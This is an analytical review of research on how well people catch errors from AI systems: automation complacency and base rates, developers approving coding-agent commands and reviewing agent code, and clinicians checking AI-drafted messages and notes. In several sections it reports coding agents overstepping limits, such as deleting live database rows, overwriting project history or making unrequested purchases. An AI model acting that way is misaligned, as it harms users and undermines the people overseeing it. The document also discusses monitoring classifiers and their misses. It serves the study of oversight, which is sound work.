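Complacency is a separate problem, which means monitoring an automated system too little because it seems to be working. In the classic demonstration, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant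 reliability detected far fewer of the system's failures than those with alternating reliability.

People detected failures very well when monitoring was their only task, whatever the system's reliability. Most experiments on checking AI resemble this easier condition because they give participants nothing else to do. A developer who writes code while an agent works in another window is closer to the simulated pilots. Experiments may therefore overestimate how well people detect errors at work, even if the participants, errors and base rate match those in the workplace.

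The 1993 result concerns constant reliability, but other research suggests that the level of reliability matters too. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a study in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, although still fewer than when they did the task by hand. Neither expertise nor simple practice solves the problem, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Operators of extremely reliable systems may hardly consider failure possible. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* gives the example of systems that fail once in ten million hours.

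Kunar's experiments combined a rare target with an imperfect aid. Students with no medical training looked for cancers in 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained one. Software marked the cancer correctly in 60 of these, marked the wrong place in 20 and marked nothing in 20. The students missed the fewest cancers when the mark was correct, more when it was in the wrong place and the most when there was no mark. Kunar also cites work by Drew and colleagues in which wrong marks did more harm when targets were rare than when they were common.

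The software in Kunar's experiments made frequent mistakes, even though the cancers were fairly rare. It missed or misplaced 40% of the cancers and put a false mark on a quarter of the normal images, so it was wrong about 26.5% of all images. The students had good reason to distrust it, but they still relied on it too much. Software that made far fewer mistakes would give people less reason to search for themselves, and the experiments don't show how much more they would then miss.

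### When a stricter criterion is reasonable

A checker who objects less often when errors are rare may be doing the right thing. The earlier rule was to reject an output if its probability of being wrong, p, exceeds R / (R + M), where R is the cost of rejecting a correct output and M the cost of missing an error. The base rate b enters because p depends on it. Let L be the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times more often wrong outputs give this impression than correct ones do. By Bayes' rule,

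p / (1 − p) = L × b / (1 − b),

so the checker should reject when

L > (R / M) × (1 − b) / b.

If both mistakes are equally bad and half the outputs are wrong, any evidence that favours an error (L above 1) is enough. If 1% are wrong, the evidence must favour an error by more than 99 to 1. In the signal detection model, the best criterion is c = ln(threshold) / d′. For a checker with a d′ of 2, this gives the following rates.

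| Base rate of errors | Cost of a miss compared with a needless rejection | Best detection rate | Best false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | Equal | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 20 times | 58% | 4% |
| 1% | 99 times | 84% | 16% |

The same skilled checker should catch 84% of errors in one job and 10% in another, so a low detection rate does not prove carelessness. It may mean that the employer and the checker disagree about how bad a missed error is.

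The mammography study by Evans and colleagues shows how much the base rate matters. At the lab rates of 88% detection and 27% false alarms, with cancer in half the cases, about 77% of recalls would be right, since 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) ≈ 0.77. At the workplace rates of 70% and 20%, with cancer in 1% of cases, only about 3% would be right:

(0.01 × 0.70) / (0.01 × 0.70 + 0.99 × 0.20) ≈ 0.03.

Almost all of this drop comes from the base rate. Radiologists who kept their lab rates at work would also be right in only about 3% of recalls. In 10,000 cases they would find 88 of the 100 cancers instead of 70, but would needlessly recall 2,673 women instead of 1,980. The workplace rates spare about 39 women a needless recall for each extra cancer missed. Wolfe doubts that fewer false alarms easily make up for more missed cancers. For a reviewer of AI-written product descriptions, 39 needless rejections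 would probably be worse than one missed error.

### What happens to average accuracy as the AI improves

Rarer errors also change whether AI help is worthwhile on average. In the study of 416 raters by Shi and colleagues, Top-N help went with a 7.3-point rise in human accuracy on questions that the model got right and a 16.1-point fall on those it got wrong. If a is the share of questions the model gets right and both figures stay the same,

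change in accuracy = 7.3a − 16.1(1 − a).

At the study's model accuracy of 65.3%, this gives a loss of about 0.8 points. The help breaks even when model accuracy is 16.1 / (7.3 + 16.1), or about 69%. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same help would add about 6 points. The threshold depends on the kind of help, and subtask delegation would break even at about 56%. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that Wickens and Dixon, in older research on automated aids, put the reliability below which an aid may do more harm than good at 70% to 75%. That this range is close to 69% may be a coincidence.

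The 6-point gain is relative to people working alone. If the study's other figures also held, people would be right about 74% of the time without help and about 80% with Top-N, while the model alone would be right 95% of the time. An organisation that cared only about average accuracy would drop the human. It would keep one only to catch the model's remaining errors, but when the model was wrong, people did worse with Top-N than without it.

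This extrapolation assumes that both effects stay the same as the model improves, and they may not. Reliability is a key influence on how much people rely on automation, according to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, so raters who came to trust a 95% accurate model might follow its errors more often. They might also follow more of its correct answers, which would increase the gain. If better models first stop making the mistakes that people easily spot, the remaining errors will be harder to catch, with or without help. Shi and colleagues' comparisons are also observational, so even the starting figures may not measure the effect of the help.

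Average accuracy is less vulnerable to this than error detection is. Without help, people answered only 36.7% of the questions the model got wrong correctly. Even if people with help got every one of those questions wrong, the gain in average accuracy when the model is right 95% of the time would shrink only from about 6 points to about 5, provided the 7.3-point gain on the questions the model got right held. An organisation that tracked only average accuracy would barely notice if its checkers stopped catching any of the AI's errors.

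### How many serious errors get through

Someone harmed by an AI error gains nothing from a high average. The number of serious errors that get past a checker is

N × e × (1 − H),

where N is the number of outputs, e the share that contain a serious error and H the detection rate for those errors.

In the 2005 search experiment, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of pictures containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. The number of missed targets per 1,000 pictures still fell, from 35 to 3, because there were far fewer targets to miss. If AI errors followed the same pattern, reviewers would miss fewer errors from a more accurate system, as long as the number of outputs stayed the same.

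But the number of outputs often grows as AI gets better and cheaper. Suppose a company's AI answers 100,000 customer requests a month. If 1% of the answers contain a serious error and checkers catch 70% of those, 300 serious errors reach customers. Now suppose a better model makes serious errors in 0.2% of answers, so the company uses it for 1,000,000 requests a month. The checkers, who now rarely see an error, catch 50%. The share of answers that reach customers with a serious error falls from 0.3% to 0.1%, but the number rises from 300 to 1,000. To keep it at 300, the checkers would have to catch 85%.

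The total number of missed errors can rise even if the detection rate holds steady. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because AI makes them easier to prepare. Even if better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. The paper also cites Bastani and Cachon's analysis, in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate, and adds that even motivated supervisors can check only a limited amount. In the customer example, ten times as many answers would require ten times as many checkers or a tenth of the time for each answer. With less time per answer, detection could fall below the assumed 50%.

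### From images to text and code

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring AI as a signal detection task in which the overseer must have access to the signs of a problem, notice them and interpret them correctly. Visual search experiments mostly test whether people notice a target. A tool among toys is easy to recognise once seen, but a reviewer can read every line of a program and still not realise that one is wrong. The reviewer may also not know exactly what to look for, since an AI can make mistakes nobody has anticipated.

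Speed differs too. Fleck and Mitroff's participants judged 1,400 pictures, at an average of less than three seconds per picture. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity explains radiologists' misses, because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. The later study by Evans and colleagues counts against this view, although rarity wasn't the only difference between its two settings. Slips of the finger seem unlikely to matter much in a careful code review. They could matter when an agent asks for permission dozens of times an hour and the person has got used to pressing "approve", especially if the approved action can't be undone.

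A stricter criterion seems the part of the effect most likely to carry over, because it comes from expecting few errors and doesn't depend on pictures. But even the direction of the shift is uncertain when checkers get no feedback. Levari and colleagues also had people judge whether proposed scientific experiments were unethical, which is closer to reviewing text than looking for tools is. There too, people became more willing to object as clearly unethical proposals became rarer.

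*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) offers limited evidence that people overseeing an AI agent are more careful just after they see it fail. The agent sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect, a fault with no obvious sign. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If a failure makes people more careful for only a task or two, people overseeing an agent that rarely fails will be less careful nearly all the time. But 35 cases are too few to establish this, and the comparison varied how recently people had seen a failure, not how common failures were.

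A direct test would give people the same AI-written texts or programs with errors in, say, 30%, 5% and 1% of them, and would vary whether they received feedback. None of the studies described here did this, and one likely reason is the time it would take. To include 50 errors at a base rate of 1%, a study needs 5,000 judgements. At three seconds each, as in visual search, that takes about four hours. At two minutes for each piece of text or code, it takes 167 hours, and far more if reviewers work as carefully as some jobs require.

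## How well do developers check the work of coding agents?

A coding agent writes software for a developer by reading files, running commands and editing code. While it works, it may ask the developer to approve individual commands. When it finishes, someone decides whether to accept the code. A bad command takes effect immediately and can permanently delete data. Bad code usually has to get past automated tests and other people before it reaches users, and developers can still fix it later.

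### One dangerous command per session

Measuring how well one person finds rare errors takes thousands of judgements, but researchers can instead show one error to each of a thousand people. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a study. Claude Code, its coding agent, normally asked users to approve commands. In auto mode, an AI classifier judges commands instead and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's systems.

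To compare people with the classifier, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of them. Anthropic also reports how often each caught a command that the other missed.

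| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers as a second check behind the classifier would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

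Testers' detection rate also fell during the session, from about 17% early on to about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habit could easily explain the drop, because people who see dozens of harmless prompts come to expect another. But testers who click through quickly may also see more prompts, so those who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start.

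Developers at work might catch more or fewer dangerous commands than the 13.6% that the testers caught. They might catch more because they have their own code and data at risk, while the testers had none at risk and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do damage. Developers also know what they asked the agent to do, which helps them notice when a command goes too far. They might catch fewer because the testers knew that someone was watching, the planted commands were obvious, and working sessions probably average far less than one dangerous command. Even if developers caught four times the share that the testers did, they would still approve almost half of such commands.

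The study gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier, so the 89% alone doesn't prove that the classifier can tell which actions to block. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives a false alarm rate for the version of the classifier it describes, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's own employees' sessions. But that version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

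In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, someone who asks an agent to clean up a code change may not want it to overwrite the project's history, and the classifier has to infer this from the request. Some of the 52 cases were in the collection because an employee had rejected the action. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so people had little chance to benefit from knowing what they had consented to.

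### When unwanted actions are common

People block many more unwanted actions when those actions are frequent and the prompts are easy to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 34 people from outside the software industry approved or denied every action an AI assistant took during a simulated day. Seven of the 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assistant's task. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

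Rarity may explain part of the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%, but the studies differ in other ways. The simulated assistant described each action in plain language, and 18 prompts are too few to form much of a habit. The participants may also have been happy with some of the extra actions, whereas approving a dangerous shell command is much less a matter of taste. While 88% of participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, only 21% approved a public post about the trip.

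### Approvals in real use

Anthropic reports that people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use, and it suspects that many of them were clicking by reflex. The approval rate can't confirm this unless we also know what share of the commands should have been rejected. An earlier Anthropic post put the rate at 93%. The difference could mean that users became less careful, the agent improved, or different people were answering the prompts.

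The figure also leaves out commands that users had exempted. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Nobody checks individual commands in those sessions, so the detection rate for the remaining prompts doesn't apply to them.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, but 3% of commands. Anthropic treats this difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with. A user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another design or want to add a requirement they forgot to mention. A perfectly attentive user would also reject plans and commands at these rates if 39% of plans and 3% of commands needed changes.

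### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. It then used a model to grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

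Only this part of the data covers actual damage, so it avoids the artificiality of the planted command. But it can't show that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode. People who work on live systems may prefer manual approval because their work is risky, which would produce more serious harm under manual approval even if the two checks were equally good. People may also use auto mode for longer tasks, which give an agent more opportunities to do damage, and this could bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

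The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of each kind is flagged. Suppose the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto sessions. Then 10,000 sessions of each kind would include about 6 flagged harmful manual sessions and 7 flagged harmful auto sessions, and auto mode's apparent advantage would disappear. The grader may also make the same mistakes as the classifier, since both are AI models. If both misclassify the same harmful command as safe, the classifier will allow it and the grader will count no harm.

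The company published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default for most subscribers, so it had an interest in a favourable comparison. Independent replication would therefore be useful, especially for the flagged-session analysis, which depends heavily on how the company selected the data. The planted-command result is harder to attribute to that interest, because the gap is very large and each tester judged the same command as the classifier.

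### Careful with code, less careful with commands

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance. An experiment on code review may therefore poorly predict how the same people respond to permission prompts.

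Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. People who use agents more may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the association remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Because these are self-reports from volunteers, they are better evidence of which habits go together than of how common the habits are.

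A permission prompt may also contain too little information for anyone to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but the danger may be inside the script, and reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't help unless the developer also opened the file. Because the collection contains only failures, it can't be used to estimate how often the same prompts worked.

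*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 developers and surveyed 115. They said that how closely they checked an agent's work depended on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. If they behave as they say, a single average detection rate will underestimate how well they check commands they consider risky and overestimate how well they check a dangerous command that looks routine.

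### Silent defects in finished code

*Looks Fine to Me*, an experiment from October 2026, tested how people check code after an agent has written it. Each of 36 programmers completed six short Python tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a silent defect in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

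Participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable result. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required checks, but often the extra steps couldn't have revealed the problem, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code.

In one task, the agent wrote code to total a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the total should have been zero. Across all tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of these they didn't realise what it meant. A record that someone ran tests or asked the agent questions is therefore weak evidence that they checked the right thing.

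Participants' confidence was no better an indicator of their accuracy than it was in the experiments with online raters. When they missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Extra time may have helped them find defects, but fixing a defect also takes time, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of working slowly.

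The 39% average would be a poor forecast for any particular team. Participants resolved between 8% and 75% of the defects depending on the task, so a different choice of tasks could have changed the average substantially. Experience with coding agents had no detectable relation to success. The six beginner programmers resolved 17% of the defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Professional developers might therefore do better on tasks this small, but their own tasks are usually much larger.

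Participants also improved from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Developers at work may wait weeks for similar feedback.

People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This apparent benefit of a recent failure is uncertain, partly because the second group had just six people. People who met the silent defect before the visible failure in each half resolved about 39%, so if the extra care had simply worn off, the six should have done about that well. They did far worse. The difference between the two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, so chance is a likely explanation for part of it.

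### Planted bugs and natural ones

An older OpenAI study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), shows how much results can depend on where the errors come from. The researchers trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to point out faults in code written by ChatGPT, and tested it on two kinds of error. The seeded errors were subtle bugs that contractors inserted into ChatGPT's answers, trying to choose ones that an AI critic would sometimes miss. The natural errors were ones that ChatGPT had made itself and that a contractor had noticed during ordinary rating work.

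The seeded bugs were more severe on average than the natural bugs and harder for people to find. The natural bugs were easier partly because the researchers could only collect bugs that someone had noticed. A detection rate on the seeded bugs would probably underestimate how often people catch ChatGPT's errors in general, while a rate on the natural bugs would probably overestimate it. The planted commands in Anthropic's study may also lead to an overestimate, because they were meant to be clearly dangerous.

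Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones in more than 80% of comparisons on seeded bugs and 63% on natural ones. The models also caught more of the seeded bugs, even though the human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to people writing shorter reviews, and then to their unfamiliarity with some of the software and the difficulty of the bugs. Giving reviewers plenty of time does not guarantee that they will detect bugs well if they lack the knowledge to use that time.

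The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers that one contractor had already rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors who saw its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without a critique, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, but both figures show that approved work contains errors. The study used only short snippets of code, and models and tasks have since changed so much that its detection rates are mainly of historical interest.

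### What a merge reveals

On GitHub, a website where developers share and review code, a person or an agent proposes a change by opening a pull request. The project's maintainers then merge it into the main code or close it. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that maintainers merged 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of people's. The median time to merge did not differ significantly between agents (1.23 hours) and people (1.04 hours).

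The lower merge rate doesn't prove that reviewers caught more errors in agents' code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which most rejections of agents' pull requests happened because reviewers abandoned the requests, the work was a duplicate, or builds or tests failed. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) describes another study, in which researchers inspected 717 closed pull requests from agents and found no visible reason for 33% of the rejections.

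Time to merge can differ from time spent reviewing. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 57.7% of the merged agent pull requests in its sample were merged within six minutes of creation. Those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge, including time spent waiting. Some of the fastest merges were probably automatic. In others, the developer who directed the agent may have checked the code before opening the pull request, which GitHub would not record.

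Evidence on how often anyone reviews agents' code also conflicts. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests without a review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the rate of about 14% for pull requests written by humans. But *Merged, Not Measured* cites research finding that most AI-generated pull requests receive no human review. The studies cover different projects, and their results may also differ because AI tools now post many reviews. A company would need to count human reviews separately to know whether people check its code.

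A human approval doesn't show what the reviewer read. For *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial technology startup, researchers had to ask the company's two engineers whether they read every changed line of agents' pull requests, because the records couldn't show it.

### Maintainers' verdicts on code that passes tests

A merge decision is also a noisy measure of whether code is good. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 patches that AI models had written for real problems in those projects. It did not tell them who had written each patch. METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the automated tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency among reviewers.

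That adjustment comes from 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, but they rated the average patch as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably about details. Since about a third of previously accepted patches failed a second review, a single approval or rejection can't serve as the correct answer for measuring other reviewers.

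The result suggests that experienced maintainers notice faults that tests miss, including code that doesn't solve the problem and code that breaks something else. This is more encouraging than the silent-defect experiment. But many rejections concerned style or the project's standards, and nobody knows how many serious faults the maintainers overlooked. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and each had only one attempt, whereas a developer can normally revise a patch after criticism. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents couldn't produce acceptable code.

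### Errors that surface after the merge

Later fixes reveal some of the errors that review missed. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked every line added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Developers and agents changed or removed agents' lines at about the same overall rate as people's, but they made corrective changes to agents' lines at a 49% higher rate (95% confidence interval 5% to 112%). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

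This still doesn't show whether reviewers are worse at checking agents' code, because the errors left after review depend on both how often errors are made and how often reviewers catch them. The agents' figure is about 1.5 times the human one. Agents could have made 1.5 times as many errors, with reviewers equally good at finding both kinds, or both could have made equally many, with reviewers missing 1.5 times as large a share of the agents' errors. If reviewers catch 60% of errors in people's code, the second explanation would mean they catch only about 41% in agents' code. A mixture of the two explanations would also fit the data. In addition, a bug fix may change lines that were not themselves wrong.

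Projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review tended to need more changes to agents' code, relative to people's code. Each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed pull requests was associated with an increase of about 6% in this ratio. Review may be preventing problems, but projects that skip it may also be careless in other ways. Together, the six project characteristics that Xia and Miller examined explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

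Other field studies disagree about whether agents' code causes more trouble than people's. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that developers reverted 10.5% of Claude Code's pull requests within 90 days and 11.5% of people's, a difference that could easily be chance. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites a study in which 3.68% of agents' pull requests were followed within 30 days by another that fixed a problem, a higher rate than for people's. A revert cancels a change, while a fix repairs it, so agents' code could need more fixes without being reverted more often. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) warns that developers sometimes revert code because of a redesign rather than a defect.

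Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much such disagreements depend on researchers' choices of analysis. They ran 88 versions of an analysis on 854,139 lines of code. Code from agents that people supervise closely, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. Code from Devin, which works with less supervision, looked less durable in 15 of 22 versions when lines from the same project were treated as independent. That number fell to 3 when the analysis accounted for one commit often changing many lines.

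When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, they also found no overall difference in how long code lasted within projects. But the corrective-maintenance result depended on how they identified bug fixes. Xia and Miller's method agreed well with a person's labels on a sample of 100 changes, so their finding may still be right for their projects. It is not yet well enough established to support a general claim that reviewers let more bugs through when an agent wrote the code.

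### More code for each reviewer

Reviewers have more code to check when engineers use coding agents. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI in early 2026. Engineers who adopted these tools merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain lasted throughout the four-month study. The engineers were not randomly assigned, so the researchers used the records of colleagues who used neither tool to estimate how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without them.

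If total review time stays the same, 24% more pull requests leaves about 19% less time for each. In weeks when engineers used the tools on five or more days, they merged 50% more pull requests than in weeks without them, which would leave a third less time for each. They may have used the tools most in weeks with easier work, so the 50% figure is a less reliable guide to the tools' effect. Both figures count pull requests rather than lines, so they miss any growth in the size of each change. According to Xia and Miller, Google reports that AI produces 75% of its new code, but that share doesn't measure how much more code each reviewer receives.

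In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code that agents produce, and 55% found large changes or changes to several files difficult to review. Experiments that use a single short function don't test reviewers under this workload. A reviewer who resolves most defects in a ten-minute exercise might resolve far fewer when the same defects are spread through the tenth large pull request of the day.

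### Tests, colleagues and later repairs

Real code review also has protections that most experiments remove. Automated tests run before a merge and catch some errors without human attention. The silent-defect experiment included basic checks but deliberately used defects that passed them, so its 39% figure applies only to errors that tests had missed. A team with better tests would have fewer such errors, but the remaining ones might be harder for people to find. The maintainers in METR's study had no working test system and had to rely on being told that the patches had passed the tests.

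Colleagues can catch errors that one reviewer misses. Half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they require additional human review for high-risk changes, but only 21% named another developer among the ways they review agents' code in general. Developers who have worked on a project for years also know which parts break easily, while participants who have just been given an unfamiliar task don't. This advantage may shrink as agents write more of the project. Already, 59% of the surveyed developers found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written.

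Reviewers can accept a small fault and repair it later, so some missed errors do little harm. In the projects that Xia and Miller followed, bug fixes accumulated fastest in the first few weeks after a merge. An experiment that counts every accepted defect as a failure will overstate the harm from faults that developers fix before they affect anyone, though not from security flaws that attackers find first.

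Fewer of these protections apply when a developer approves a command, so the detection rate at that moment matters more. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems. Its study doesn't show how well they would do this, because the testers had nothing at stake. For six of the seven types of action in Wu and colleagues' survey, developers of safety-critical systems said they approved actions without close review more often than other developers did.

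## Do clinicians catch errors in notes and messages drafted by AI?

A doctor who reviews an AI-written document has to compare it with the patient's record, medical knowledge and memories of the patient, because the doctor can't test it the way a developer can run an agent's code. Hospitals use AI to draft two common kinds of document. Some software suggests replies to messages that patients send through an online portal, and the clinician can edit the suggestion or write a reply from scratch. AI scribes record the conversation during a visit, transcribe it and write a clinical note. Clinicians must review each reply before they send it and each note before they sign it.

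### Wrong drafts in a simulated inbox

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 practising primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained a significant error. One draft misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines, and one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses when the patient was a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

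The physicians' detection rate was at most 35% for each of the four errors, and 25% for the one in the case of the child with ketoacidosis. Only one physician corrected all four. The sample was small (20 physicians), so an observed rate of 35% is compatible with a true rate of about 18% to 57%.

Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the wrong reply without editing it. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. Studies of real clinics mostly measure edits, but an edited draft may still contain errors.

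All 20 physicians in the simulation worked from AI drafts, so it can't show how many would have made the same mistake without AI. Some might have overlooked the signs of ketoacidosis in the patient's message anyway. The trial in which 44 doctors received diagnostic advice from ChatGPT has the same limitation.

Although 22% of the drafts contained errors, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many good drafts may have made physicians less vigilant. If so, physicians could catch an even smaller share of errors in a clinic where wrong drafts are rarer. But they might do better with patients they know and could harm by missing something.

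### Drafts that clinicians can ignore

Clinicians appear more selective in real use. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital for 16 weeks. Clinicians could start each reply from the AI's draft or from a blank reply, and the software did not let them send a draft immediately. They sent 919 messages and started 58% of them from the draft. They kept more than a tenth of the draft's text in 43% of those replies, or about a quarter of all the messages they sent.

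The true share may be somewhat higher, because clinicians probably also borrowed from the draft in some of the replies that fell below the one-tenth cut-off. On a second measure, those replies had a median overlap of 58% with the draft, compared with 16% for replies started from a blank message.

Reviews of other clinics also find that clinicians use few drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists three live studies in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In one of these studies, they used only 2.6% of the drafts with minimal or no edits. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports low adoption and an almost universal need for edits.

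These findings are compatible with the simulation because they measure something different. Physicians in the simulation were asked to review every draft, whereas clinicians at work can ignore drafts they don't like. Low use limits harm even if people are poor at finding errors. In another study covered by Hu and colleagues, radiation oncologists judged that about 7% of AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Suppose 70 of 1,000 drafts are this dangerous, and clinicians miss the danger in 65% of those they use. About 45 dangerous replies would reach patients if clinicians used every draft, but only about 9 would if they used a random 20%.

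This protection weakens as clinicians use more drafts. In the study that began with 17.5% use, the figure rose to 35.8% at follow-up, after nurses had joined. Better drafts would encourage more use, and clinicians may also check them less carefully if errors are rarer.

Clinicians might catch errors by discarding wrong drafts, which edits don't record, but a discarded draft doesn't necessarily mean that they noticed an error. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that Dartmouth researchers compared AI drafts with 146,000 real portal conversations. The drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions or included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. A doctor might therefore delete a draft because it is too long, without noticing anything dangerous in it.

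The time clinicians spend isn't a clear sign of careful checking either. In the Dutch study, those who kept a substantial part of the draft took a median of 53 seconds to start their reply, versus 34 seconds for those who began with a blank one. They then spent less time writing, so the total time was about the same. Reading the draft probably explains the extra 19 seconds, but the delay doesn't show whether they compared the draft with the patient's record.

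### How many AI-written notes contain errors?

Some estimates of how often AI-drafted clinical notes contain errors come from the doctors who use them. At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians volunteered to try an AI scribe for two months in 2024. Taylor, Jost and colleagues asked them to assess some of its drafts for *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026). The physicians reported omissions in 18% of 356 drafts and hallucinations (statements the AI had made up) in 11.5%. In 5.3% of drafts, they found an error that posed a serious or imminent risk if nobody corrected it, such as a wrong dose or a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient who didn't have it.

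These figures include only errors that the physicians noticed. If 5.3% of the pilot's 7,545 drafts contained a serious error, there were about 400 such drafts. A detection rate of 90% would leave about 40 uncorrected, and a rate of 50% about 200. The pilot can't show which rate is closer to the truth.

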